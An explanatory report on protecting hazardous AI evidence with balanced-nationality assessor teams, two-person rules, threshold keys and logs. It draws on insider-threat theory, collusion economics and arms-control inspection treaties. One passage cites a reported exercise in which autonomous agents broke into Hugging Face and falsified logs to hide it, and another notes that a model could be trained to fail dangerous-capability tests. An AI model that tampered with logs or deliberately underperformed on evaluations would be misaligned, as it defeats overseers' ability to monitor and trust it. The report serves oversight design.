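# Mixed-nationality teams and multi-party access controls for people who assess hazardous AI evidence

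## What the controls are and what they are meant to prevent

An organisation forms a mixed-nationality team by deliberately choosing members from several states, often including rivals. A multi-party access control is a rule or device that prevents anyone from reaching or using something sensitive alone. Banks and armed forces have relied on such controls for decades. Both methods could be applied to people who decide, on behalf of many governments, whether an artificial intelligence system has become so dangerous that its developer must stop training it, though no one has that job yet.

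Any international agreement with a "capability-based trigger" would need people to assess hazardous AI evidence. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, used the term in an interview with The Indian Express. Under such a trigger, authorities step in because of what a model has become able to do. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed checkpoints of this kind for AI laboratories, with outside evaluators working inside the laboratories. An international version would need evaluators whom rival governments would believe.

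Suppose six assessors, two American, two Chinese, one French and one Brazilian, meet in a locked room at an American company's data centre. Assessors examine evidence for an international body and contribute to its finding, the formal conclusion on whether a model has crossed the agreed threshold. These six have two weeks to decide whether the company's unreleased model can break into a power grid's control system without human help. If they find that it can, training halts, the company loses months of work and its Chinese competitors gain ground. If they wrongly find that it cannot, the company goes on building something that could black out a country. By the end, all six will have seen information that a foreign intelligence service would pay a lot for.

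A mixed-nationality team can run into trouble if governments merely suspect that one of its assessors is a spy, and the governments concerned have given each other plenty of reasons for suspicion. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies formally accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to train their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China called the accusation groundless. After that, the US government would be unlikely to welcome a Chinese assessor into the locked room where the evidence is examined.

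China is suspicious of American motives too. Amodei's essay in favour of pacing AI development also calls for preserving the American lead, partly by blocking chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effects of any such safety proposal along with its merits. If the model being assessed were Chinese and the two Americans voted to halt it, Chinese officials would ask whether the vote served American interests.

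### Three harms

A disloyal assessor can disclose material, skew the finding, or carry out an unauthorised act. These harms often occur together, but they happen in different ways, so a safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent another.

Disclosure means passing on what one has seen to a government, a company or anyone else with no right to it. It requires no access beyond what the job gives. It can happen years after the assessment, in a conversation that leaves no trace, and nobody can reverse it. Even a small disclosure can be valuable, and an assessor can make one without taking any documents, for example by telling a ministry at home that the American model is about six months ahead or that a certain training technique works after all.

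Skewing the finding means pushing the body's conclusion towards the answer that suits one's own side. An assessor can do this in many ways without lying. She can argue for easier or harder tests. She can decide how much effort to put into drawing out an ability, and a model that fails at the first request may succeed after a day of patient help. She can also influence how the report treats an ambiguous run. Suppose the model in the example breaks into a replica of the grid in three attempts out of twenty, and the agreement speaks of a model that can do so "reliably". An American assessor might honestly think that three in twenty falls short, while a Chinese assessor might honestly think that it is plenty. Skewing is hard to police because deliberate distortion, unconscious loyalty and ordinary disagreement can all produce the same vote. A skewed finding can halt a harmless model or let a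 dangerous one through.

Unauthorised acts include copying a file to a hidden drive, altering a test result, swapping one version of the model for another and planting software on the test machine. They are in some respects the easiest harms to guard against, because each happens at a particular time and place, where a lock can block it, a colleague can see it or a machine can record it.

An unauthorised act is often a means to one of the other harms. A thief copies a file to disclose it, and someone who tampers with results usually wants a different finding. This report treats unauthorised acts separately because disclosure and skewing can both happen without them. A cabinet with two locks protects very well against a lone thief, but it does not stop either keyholder from disclosing what they remember or voting to skew the finding.

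### Four controls

Balancing nationalities controls who assesses the evidence, and it mainly protects the finding. In the example, neither the two Americans nor the two Chinese form a majority of the six assessors alone, so a government that wanted to fix the result would need to win over assessors from other countries. A balanced team does not stop a member from pocketing a drive, and it gives several governments, rather than one, a national who has seen the evidence.

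Under a two-person rule, no one may access or act on sensitive material unless a second authorised person is present or approves. For example, a bank might split a vault's combination between two employees so that neither can open it alone. For AI evidence, the equivalent might be a computer that holds the model and unlocks only when two assessors each enter a code. US Air Force policy on critical weapons also requires each person to know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong. This is easy with a vault but much harder with an AI system, because someone could watch a colleague type commands for three hours without understanding them well enough to spot a problem.

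Mutual observation puts nationals of rival states side by side, so that each can see and report what the other does. One of the Americans and one of the Chinese share a screen, and each is free to tell superiors if the other tries to open a folder outside the agreed list. Two Americans could satisfy a two-person rule but not provide mutual observation, which depends on the watcher having no wish to cover for the person watched. If observation were the only control, the Chinese assessor could report the American's act but not block it. An observer also generally has to see some of the secret material to check what a colleague does with it, so each observer is another possible source of disclosure.

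Logged joint access requires several parties to act together to open a file, and keeps a record of each opening that none of them can alter alone. The body might encrypt the test results and divide the key among five holders, any three of whom could open the file. Cryptographers call this a "k-of-n" threshold scheme, in this case three-of-five. Every opening would add an entry to a log, and each holder would keep a copy, so anyone who wanted to erase an entry would have to alter all five copies.

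The separate copies matter because the AI system being tested, as well as the people involved, could tamper with the log. If the only copy is on the machine under test, the system may be able to alter it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs.

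A body could combine all four, for instance by seating assessors from two rival countries at a terminal that requires both their codes and sends a log of every command to several capitals. It would still need to know what each part does. The two-code lock prevents an act, while the log mostly lets someone discover it afterwards, and the prospect of discovery may deter it. Later discovery is often good enough for tampering, because the team can throw out the result and repeat the test, but it comes too late if a model has leaked.

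### How the controls differ from vetting

When officials have doubts about loyalty, they usually vet candidates, examining their finances, contacts and past to try to predict whether they will be trustworthy. The four controls limit what an untrustworthy person can do, in case that prediction is wrong.

Vetting can become out of date, because an assessor with a clean record can later run into debt or learn that someone has threatened a relative. In an international body, many assessors might also be seconded, meaning that a government lends them and usually keeps paying them. That government has presumably vetted them, but for loyalty to itself. Evidence that satisfies the Chinese government about a Chinese assessor does not reassure the US government, which cannot look closely into the life of a Chinese official in Beijing. Both governments can, however, inspect rules about locks, codes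 and seating.

Vetting is still necessary with these controls. Each control can fail through collusion, when enough people secretly cooperate to defeat it, and the likelihood of that depends on how many disloyal people are admitted. Each can also suffer a common-cause failure, in which a single event or pressure defeats several safeguards at once. For example, the second key adds very little if one government can coerce both keyholders, or if both locks run on the same faulty software.

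### Five kinds of hazardous AI evidence

Hazardous AI evidence is material that a body needs to reach its finding and that could cause harm if it leaked. At least five kinds matter, and they differ in how a leak would cause harm and how easily one person could leak them.

The first is the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model, modify it and train it further. Zhao points out that once people have downloaded copies of an openly released model, the original developer has little power to control or withdraw them. A stolen copy is similarly hard to control or withdraw, and the thief can try to remove the developer's safeguards. But the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so a thief has to copy them, and locks, witnesses and logs have some chance of preventing or detecting that.

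Unpublished training methods are at the opposite extreme. A method may be a particular way of preparing data, or a sequence of training stages that works where the obvious sequence does not, and an expert could memorize the essentials. A competitor who learned them would save the cost of the failed experiments that led to them. The American accusations about distillation concern model outputs, which any customer can obtain. If outputs are valuable enough to justify a campaign to collect them, training methods are presumably worth more.

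A test transcript records what testers asked a model and what it answered. To show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers have to ask it for that help and keep the reply. A transcript that is more convincing as evidence is therefore also more useful to someone who wants the weapon. Transcripts may also contain the wording that got past the model's refusals, which might work on versions already on sale.

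A test of an AI's hacking ability can leave the team with several working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to break into it. If the flaws are new, every user of the affected software is exposed until its maker writes a fix and the user installs it. The team could warn the maker at once, which would eventually make the exploits harmless, but an assessor whose government collects such tools might prefer to delay the warning.

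Secret test questions are mostly harmless in themselves, but a leak destroys the test. In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer wants a low score, and a developer who obtained the questions could train a model to fail them. The finding would then be skewed even if every assessor behaved impeccably on the day. The state whose company is under examination has the strongest motive to obtain the questions, and having one of its nationals on the team gives it an obvious route.

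Access controls protect weights far better than they protect methods or questions, which people can remember. The main way to protect methods and questions is to let fewer people see them, which conflicts with having a large, balanced team.

### The diplomatic setting in late 2026

The six assessors remain hypothetical, because the United States and China have announced talks and a hotline but no inspectors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first round of talks in September 2026, and at the Washington summit that followed, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes AI. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again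 in Shenzhen on 19 November, the scope and operation of the channel were still unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump came home promising "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two sides had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. In The Straits Times' *What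 to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Researchers have nevertheless begun the groundwork. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss several ways for the two countries to check each other's commitments, and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the hotline's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

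## Theory: how adding people changes the risks of leaks, false findings and deadlock

Adding an assessor to a team makes some harms less likely and others more likely, and basic probability shows which. The examples below assume that each assessor has the same chance, p, of being disloyal, independently of the others, and set p at 0.02, or one in fifty. This number is illustrative, because nobody can know the right one for a team that does not exist, but setting it at zero would be a mistake. In an interview with Stanford News (2017), Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studies nuclear security, said that security agencies commonly assume, wrongly, that background checks will solve the insider problem. He added that foreign intelligence agencies had got insiders at two American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, to provide classified information about nuclear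 weapons.

### Three formulas

Some acts need everyone's cooperation. For example, a computer that holds a model's weights might unlock only when every keyholder enters a code. With one keyholder, the chance that a thief can open it is p. With two, both have to be disloyal, and the chance of that is p², or one in 2,500 when p is 0.02. With n keyholders, the chance is pⁿ.

By contrast, a single assessor can leak a secret. Each assessor keeps it with probability 1 − p, so all n keep it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of a leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is about 0.04 for two people and 0.114 for six.

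The risk of deadlock grows with the number of assessors in the same way as the risk of leaks. Suppose the body requires unanimity, and let q be the chance that any one assessor refuses to support a finding that the evidence justifies. Assessors may refuse out of loyalty, on orders or from honest doubt, so q is presumably much larger than p. The examples use q = 0.2, which is also only illustrative. The finding passes only if nobody refuses, so it fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

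| Assessors | Misuse that needs all of them | Leak of a secret they all see | Failure of a unanimous finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.040 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.000008 | 0.059 | 0.49 |
| 6 | about 1 in 16 billion | 0.114 | 0.74 |

A body can reduce the risk of deadlock by giving up unanimity. If any two votes out of three are enough, a justified finding fails only when at least two assessors refuse. The probability that exactly two refuse is 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.096, and the probability that all three refuse is 0.008. The total failure rate is therefore 0.104, compared with 0.2 for a lone assessor. However, two disloyal assessors out of three can now approve a false finding, and the chance of having at least two is about 0.0012, three times the figure for a unanimous pair. For the six assessors in the data centre, requiring four votes out of six gives a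 failure rate of 0.099 and a chance of about two in a million that at least four are disloyal.

Those last figures make majority voting look better than it is, because they assume that honest members all see the truth and vote for it. Honest members will split when the evidence is ambiguous. If three honest assessors think that three successful break-ins out of twenty meet the agreement's standard and two think they do not, the sixth assessor decides the result, and that person has a 0.02 chance of being disloyal.

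The effect of deadlock depends on what happens when there is no finding. Every blocked vote benefits the company's government if the company may keep training until the body finds its model dangerous, but benefits the company's rivals if it must stop until the body finds the model safe. If the treaty requires unanimity, its drafters therefore give one side a veto when they choose the default.

An assessment body can use different numbers of people for different tasks. For example, two people could hold keys to the weights, two could see the secret test questions, and all six could vote. But assessors who had not seen the questions would have to trust a colleague's judgement that the questions were fair, even though the team was balanced because governments would not accept each other's assurances.

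### When one cause turns several people

The table's figure of one in 16 billion for six keyholders is not believable because it leaves out common-cause failure, such as a government ordering all its nationals on the team to cooperate.

To allow for this, let b be the share of p that comes from a cause affecting everyone in the group. If p is 0.02 and b is 0.1, each assessor has a 0.002 chance of turning because of the shared cause and a 0.018 chance of turning for a private reason, such as a debt. Two keyholders both turn if the shared cause arises or if each has a private reason, so the chance is about bp + ((1 − b)p)² = 0.002 + 0.000324, or 0.0023. (The sum is approximate because it double-counts the very small chance that both happen.) Joint misuse is therefore nearly six times as likely as the simple formula predicts, even though only a tenth of each assessor's risk is shared.

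The shared cause also removes most of the benefit of adding a third keyholder. If keyholders are independent, a third cuts the risk from 0.0004 to 0.000008. With b at 0.1, the risk falls only from 0.0023 to 0.0020, because the shared cause contributes 0.002 however many keys there are. To get below 0.002, a body has to choose keyholders with less in common.

Two American or two Chinese assessors share a government that can coerce them both. The same agency probably vetted them, and it may have missed the same problems in each. They may also both sincerely believe that their country ought to win. If b is 0.5 for two people from the same country, the chance of joint misuse is 0.0101, about half the risk of trusting a single person. If b is 0.01 for an American and a Chinese assessor, the chance is 0.0006. Both values of b are guesses, but the argument holds as long as the second is much smaller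 than the first.

The value for rivals will not be zero. A company with billions at stake can bribe people of any nationality. Two assessors may both believe that the world needs the model, or become friends over two weeks in a locked room. Their governments might also privately agree to overlook something about each other's models. Mixing nationalities doesn't protect against such a deal if everyone on the team comes from those two countries.

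Shared causes of disloyalty make leaks slightly less likely, because when disloyalty is clustered, more teams are entirely loyal. Six compatriots with b at 0.5 have a 0.068 chance of including at least one leaker, compared with 0.113 for six people from different states with b at 0.01. Mixing nationalities therefore makes joint theft much less likely but a leak more likely, even before accounting for how many governments would want to know what the assessors saw.

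### When every assessor reports home

Many assessors may also disclose evidence without being disloyal, because a government that seconds an official may expect a full account afterwards as part of the job. The cautious assumption is that every member reports home, which sets p at 1 for disclosure. Under the formula, the probability of a leak is then 1 for a team of any size.

The number of governments that learn the secret still varies. The six assessors come from four countries, so four governments receive reports. A second Chinese assessor adds no new recipient, though she may remember things that her colleague forgot. Replacing her with an Indian assessor would add a fifth government. If the governments guard what they learn, the secret may still be kept from terrorists or criminals, but the participating states cannot keep it from one another. The only remedy for that is to let the assessors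 see less.

Mixing nationalities still makes joint misuse harder. If an American and a Chinese assessor each hold one of the two codes for an American model's weights, copying the weights requires both governments to agree to the theft, and the American government would have to help give away a model it has strong reason to keep. The protection is weaker if the model is French, because the American and Chinese governments might both want a copy. A national of the inspected state should therefore hold one of the codes. That person is the least likely to help steal the weights but also, for the same reason, the least likely to vote for a finding against the company that made them.

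Mixing nationalities partly protects the finding itself. Suppose the American model really is dangerous and a finding needs four votes out of six. Both Americans vote against it on instructions, and both Chinese assessors vote for it. The finding then passes only if the French and Brazilian assessors both vote for it. If each independently votes against it with probability 0.2, the finding fails with probability 0.36. That is much higher than the 0.099 for six people who judge independently, but an all-American team under the same instructions would reject the finding every time.

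The same four-vote rule with two rival blocs protects a company from a wrongful halt much better than it protects everyone else from a dangerous model. If the model is harmless but Beijing wants it halted, the two Chinese assessors again need the votes of both the French and the Brazilian assessor. If each of those two has an independent 0.02 chance of yielding to Beijing, the plan succeeds with probability 0.0004. Drafters who worry more about failing to halt a dangerous model could require only three votes for a halt. The Chinese assessors would then need just one of the two neutral assessors, and the chance of a contrived halt would rise to about 0.04.

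### The economics of collusion

The formulas treat disloyalty as a fixed trait, but people also respond to bribes, rewards and the risk of exposure. Economists have studied this with models in which a principal sends a supervisor to find out the truth about an agent. Here the international body is the principal, the company is the agent and the assessors are the supervisors. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) argued that coalitions within an organisation can considerably reduce how much effort supervisors make and how much information they pass on. A version he published in 1986 had only one supervisor.

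Adding another supervisor is the obvious remedy, though it raises the question of who watches the newcomer. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, showed that two supervisors can watch each other, even if both would take a bribe. Suppose a company gains 100 units from a false report that its model is safe. It will pay no more than 100 in bribes, so it can offer two assessors at most 50 each. The body announces that if the two reports disagree, it will check the evidence, pay the truthful assessor 60 and impose a penalty worth 60 on the liar. An assessor then faces these payoffs:

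| | Colleague tells the truth | Colleague lies |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor tells the truth | 0 | 60 |
| Assessor lies | −10 | 50 |

Each assessor earns more by telling the truth, whatever the colleague does. They would get 50 each if both lied and nothing if both told the truth, but neither can rely on the other to lie. In general, the scheme works if the penalty is at least as large as the bribe and the reward is larger than the bribe. The scheme also caps the reward at the company's total gain, since a higher reward would tempt the company and an assessor to stage a bribe, expose it and split the money.

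This result is elegant, but nearly all of its assumptions would be hard to meet in an AI assessment. A footnote in the paper says that the supervisors must not communicate, and that collusion becomes more likely if the game repeats. The paper treats this as tolerable for a government or large corporation with a very large pool of supervisors. An international body would have to draw on the small number of people who can both test a frontier model and win the approval of several governments. They would meet repeatedly and spend each assessment in the same room.

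Another problem is that the reward has to exceed half of what the company stands to gain, and if the gain from an unreleased model runs to billions, no international body could pay it. The body may also be unable to impose the penalty. It can dismiss a seconded assessor, but only his home government can imprison him, and that government may have told him to lie.

Rivalry between states might supply the missing reward. A Chinese assessor who exposed an American company's bribe would presumably be promoted at home, at no cost to the international body. This seems the best economic reason to pair rivals rather than strangers. The incentive fails when both governments want the same false answer. It also gives an assessor whose government rewards accusations a motive to invent one. Kofman and Lawarrée's model leaves out this danger because it assumes that a supervisor cannot falsify evidence without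 the agent's help, which rules out framing an innocent company.

The model also assumes that both supervisors see the truth perfectly and that the honest one can prove it. Often an AI assessor could not. An assessor who stops trying too early can truthfully report that the AI model failed the test. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, study bribes paid to supervisors to stop monitoring, which leave them with nothing to misreport. They show that a principal can ignore the problem if supervision tends to produce information cheaply. Drawing out an AI model's abilities can be slow and expensive, so a body assessing AI probably cannot ignore it. It could partly compensate by fixing the number of attempts and hours in advance, so that assessors who did less would visibly break the rules.

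Harsher consequences for the company do not necessarily help. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) found that raising a manager's punishment also raises the bribe the manager may offer the auditor, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. A treaty that halts training gives a company more reason to corrupt its assessors than a treaty that demands extra safeguards.

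Sending two assessors every time is expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée's 1996 paper also covers the case where the body orders a second inspection only some of the time, after the first assessor has given the company a clean report. If the body never tells assessors whether they are first or second, or always tells them, it cannot rule out collusion even with unlimited penalties, because nobody ever pays a penalty when everybody takes the bribe. The body can prevent this by telling the second assessor only some of the time. A second assessor who has been told, and who can see that the clean report was false, knows that there is a reward to collect, so he will ask for a bribe that the company cannot afford on top of the one it has already paid.

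To put numbers on their conditions, let the company's gain be 100 again. Suppose the body orders a second inspection after half of all clean reports, and in half of those cases tells the second assessor that there was a first. Collusion then fails if the reward is 90 and the penalty is above 210. The body needs fewer staff but has to promise larger rewards and penalties. The risk of a leak also falls, from about 0.04 with two assessors every time to about 0.03, because often only one person sees the evidence. However, the scheme requires that an uninformed assessor cannot guess whether someone came before, so the body could not publish the first report until it had decided whether to order another. The authors call the impossibility result behind the scheme "knife-edge", because it depends on the reward never exceeding the agent's gain.

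Preventing all collusion can cost more than tolerating some of it. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) consider a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, and so must reward both kinds for refusing bribes. Tolerating some bribery may be sensible for a tax office, which loses some revenue when an auditor is corrupt, but not where a single corrupt report could release a model capable of blacking out a country.

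A principal can divide the work among supervisors so that each one knows less, instead of having them duplicate it. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) show that splitting tasks among several self-interested regulators can limit the harm that any of them does by colluding with the firm they regulate. The result depends on the regulators making only "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever it had to hide. Regulators willing to make offers that some firms would refuse might behave differently.

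Dividing AI evidence among assessors has an advantage that does not depend on bribery. Suppose six assessors work in three pairs, one with the test questions, one with the transcripts and one with the exploits. Each part then has a leak risk of 0.04, compared with 0.114 if all six saw everything. The chance that something leaks is still 0.114, but one disloyal person can give away only a third of the evidence. Each pair would need to contain rivals, or a government could dominate one part of the assessment. A team of six people of four nationalities cannot form three pairs that each have an American and a Chinese member. The body would have to either enlarge the team or accept that one of the two rivals never sees part of the evidence.

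### Whether more watchers give more security

Everything above assumes that adding an assessor does not change how the others behave. Sagan disputed that assumption for guards at nuclear sites. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to post more guards there, but Sagan warned in his 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that doing so could increase the risks it was meant to reduce. He gave three reasons.

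One was common-mode error, in which an added component creates a fault that disables all the components. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains it with Sagan's example of an aircraft. A second engine keeps the plane flying if the first one stops, but every additional engine can also catch fire, and a single fire can destroy the plane. Among guards, the equivalent of a fire is an insider who helps the attackers. The leak formula applies here too, because one bad member is enough and each recruit adds another chance of having one. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which Sagan later wrote with Matthew Bunn of Harvard and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences published, cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

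Another was social shirking, where people do less because they expect someone else to do it. This can cancel the gain from an extra observer. Suppose one assessor working alone would notice 60 per cent of a colleague's forbidden commands. Two equally alert observers working independently would catch 84 per cent, because a command would go unnoticed only if both missed it. If each relaxes and notices only 40 per cent, the pair catches 64 per cent, hardly better than one person working alone. If each notices less than about 37 per cent, the pair does worse than that one person. Again, these rates are invented to show when a second observer stops helping.

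Sagan's remaining reason was overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take bigger risks. A company might put its most dangerous model on the test machine because six assessors are watching, even though it would have hesitated with two.

Ghaffarzadegan tested the three ideas in a computer simulation. The simulated managers hire more guards when they see a gap in security, and the strength of the force is the number of guards multiplied by the effectiveness of each. When hiring only added strength, security rose to the desired level. When infiltration also became more likely as the force outgrew the managers' ability to control it, security improved at first but fell before reaching that level. Managers responded by hiring still more guards, which let in more infiltrators, until the budget ran out. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration worse. Overcompensation did not cause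 a reversal, though it left the system more exposed to common-mode error. Because Ghaffarzadegan built the link between size and infiltration into the simulation and held the capacity for control constant, the results show that Sagan's argument is coherent but give little evidence of how often real organisations get into such trouble.

Ghaffarzadegan summarises some of the objections specialists raised to Sagan's argument. Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls. Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy in the engineering sense, because any given guard may not be able to do the job. His doubt also applies to AI assessors, since a diplomat who cannot follow the commands on a shared screen is no substitute for a colleague who understands them.

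Before the two men wrote their guide, Matthew Bunn had replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*. He accepted that a larger force is more likely to contain a traitor, but pointed out that a small one may not have enough people to apply a two-person rule to its critical tasks. A larger force can ensure that at least two people are always present wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. He noted that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

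For AI evidence, whether Bunn's or Sagan's argument is stronger depends largely on whether a colleague can prevent the leak. A colleague can prevent theft of the weights, so Bunn's argument is stronger there. A body with enough staff to keep two rivals beside the machine day and night reduces the risk of theft from p to something nearer p². Sagan's argument is stronger for training methods and anything else an assessor can memorise, because each person added to the room is another who could leak the information.

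## Treaty rules on the nationality of inspectors

Arms control negotiators have often had to decide which countries' citizens may enter sensitive chemical plants, missile bases and nuclear sites. Some treaties bar nationals of states with a stake in the inspection, and some let the inspected state reject inspectors it distrusts. Others allocate inspector posts by region or have rival states inspect each other. Many treaties combine several of these rules.

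### Keeping interested states off the team

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of violating the treaty can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, chooses the team. "No national of the requesting State Party or the inspected State Party" may join it, according to the treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

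The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, published by the CTBTO (the organisation preparing to run it), contains the same rule in the same words. The treaty would let up to 40 inspectors search as much as 1,000 square kilometres for signs of a secret nuclear explosion. FAS's *On-Site Inspections*, an American article-by-article analysis of the test-ban rules, attributes the exclusion to objectivity and the wish "to avoid even the appearance of favoritism" towards either state.

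Excluding inspectors by nationality mainly protects the finding. In the earlier example, a justified finding against an American model failed 36 per cent of the time when the American and Chinese assessors voted with their governments. If the body replaces those four assessors with people who judge independently, the failure rate falls to about 10 per cent. The improvement depends on the replacements being independent, but the rule restricts only their nationality. For example, a British inspector could join an inspection that the United States had requested, or one of an American site.

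The rule would also make it harder for an AI body to staff its teams. If China requested the assessment, only the French and Brazilian members of the original six could stay. The body would have to find four more people able to test a frontier model, without recruiting from the two countries that probably have the most of them. If the assessment instead began automatically when a model reached an agreed checkpoint, there would be no requesting state, so the rule would exclude the Americans but not the Chinese, although the Chinese government would care just as much about the result.

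Barring two nationalities achieves little if the remaining inspectors take orders from their own governments. The convention's main text forbids inspectors to "seek or receive instructions from any Government" and forbids governments to try to influence them. The OPCW employs its inspectors, so it can at least dismiss one who breaks the rule. Divided loyalty is more likely under the test-ban treaty, because governments, and not only the organisation's head, can nominate inspectors.

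Excluding both states' nationals does less to prevent leaks and unauthorised acts. It removes one obvious way for secrets to reach the requesting state, but it also removes the inspected state's nationals, who have the strongest reason to guard the material. Both treaties compensate by letting the inspected state send representatives to accompany the inspectors, as long as the representatives do not delay or hinder the work.

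An AI treaty could also use escorts to guard a model's weights. An American escort could hold one of the codes without having a vote on the finding, so the escort's loyalties would not skew the result. The treaty would need to stop the escort from withholding the code to block the assessment, perhaps by treating a refusal as a failed test.

#### The requesting state's observer

A state that demands an inspection will want to be present while others decide whether its suspicion was justified, so both treaties let it propose an observer, who may be one of its own nationals. Under the test-ban treaty, the observer can be a trained inspector from the official list, so someone whose nationality bars her from the inspection team may still travel with it.

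The observer has no say in the finding. She can make recommendations, but a chemical weapons team has to consider them only "to the extent it deems appropriate". The inspected state should normally accept her but may refuse, and any refusal is recorded in the inspection report. If accepted, she can enter the site only as far as that state allows. But she has the right to communicate with her embassy throughout the inspection, and the team must keep her informed about its work and findings.

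This arrangement helps protect the finding, because a suspicious government gets a witness who can complain if the team ignores something. It is much less suitable for protecting AI secrets. A Chinese observer at an American data centre could learn from the team which attacks had worked and report them to her embassy. Under an AI treaty, she could be allowed to confirm that the team ran the agreed tests for the agreed number of hours without seeing the transcripts or exploits. The Chinese government might find that inadequate if it thought the tests were too easy.

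#### Access for one inspector

Even when interested states are excluded, the rest of the team may not see the evidence together. The chemical weapons rules allow the inspected state to negotiate "managed access", meaning limits on what inspectors may see. The state can cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to showing whether particular substances are present. In exceptional cases, it can admit "only individual inspectors" to certain parts of a site.

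Admitting only one person reduces the number who can leak a secret, but it gives up the protection of having a colleague present. If only the Brazilian assessor can see how a company trained its model, the other assessors have to rely on her account and cannot tell whether she missed something or chose not to report it. When a finding depends on what the assessors see, an AI body would do better to admit two people of different nationalities and accept the somewhat higher risk of a leak.

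### Letting the inspected state refuse people

Governments have been reluctant to let an international body send any inspector it chooses. In 1999, Mohamed ElBaradei listed common features of non-proliferation agreements in *Disarmament Forum*, a journal of the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). One was that the inspected party has a role in choosing inspectors. At the time, ElBaradei headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons.

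The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification* describes how members accept or reject chemical weapons inspectors. The OPCW sends every member a list of proposed inspectors, with their nationalities, ranks and qualifications. Each member has 30 days after acknowledging the list to reject anyone on it in writing, without having to give a reason. Anyone it does not reject counts as accepted. A member can also object later to an inspector it has accepted, and the objection takes effect 30 days after the OPCW receives it. A rejected inspector cannot work on that member's territory but can still inspect other countries.

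The Chemical Weapons Convention limits a state's power to refuse inspectors in two ways. Once a state knows that an inspection is coming, it cannot remove anyone named on the team. It must also accept enough inspectors for the OPCW to do its work, and the head of the OPCW can take the matter to the governing council if refusals hinder that work. The test-ban treaty has similar limits, which FAS says are meant to stop a state from using refusals to delay or prevent an inspection. FAS also notes that the treaty does not specify how many inspectors are enough.

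More importantly for a balanced team, these limits concern how many inspectors a state accepts, not their nationalities. Suppose an AI body lists 60 assessors, 15 of them Chinese, and the US government rejects those 15. No Chinese assessor could then enter an American data centre, but the body's head would struggle to show that the refusals had obstructed its work, because it could still choose six people from the remaining 45.

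The effect on the finding could be large. Suppose two independent assessors replace the two Chinese members, while both Americans stay and vote against the finding on instructions. A finding that needs four votes then needs the support of all four other members. If each independently refuses to support it with probability 0.2, it fails with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59, compared with 0.36 for the original team. China would probably retaliate by rejecting American assessors. Each country would then be assessed by a team that included its own nationals but none of its rival's, which is worse than barring both countries' nationals.

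A right of refusal protects against leaks and unauthorised acts. If American intelligence agencies learned that an assessor worked for a foreign spy service, the US government would want to keep him out without explaining how it knew. A better clause could preserve that right while protecting the balance of nationalities. For example, each state could reject any individual but would have to accept at least five assessors from every nationality that is guaranteed a place. The United States could then exclude the people who worried it most, but it would still have to admit some Chinese assessors whom it could not vet.

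#### Iran

A state can weaken inspections by rejecting only some inspectors. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said they made up about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran, but acknowledged that Iran's agreement with the agency formally permitted the withdrawal. The IAEA could still send other inspectors, but they would not necessarily know the Iranian plants as well. An AI inspection body would be especially vulnerable to this tactic because so few people can draw out a frontier model's hidden abilities. A company's government could reject the best testers and still accept many less capable ones.

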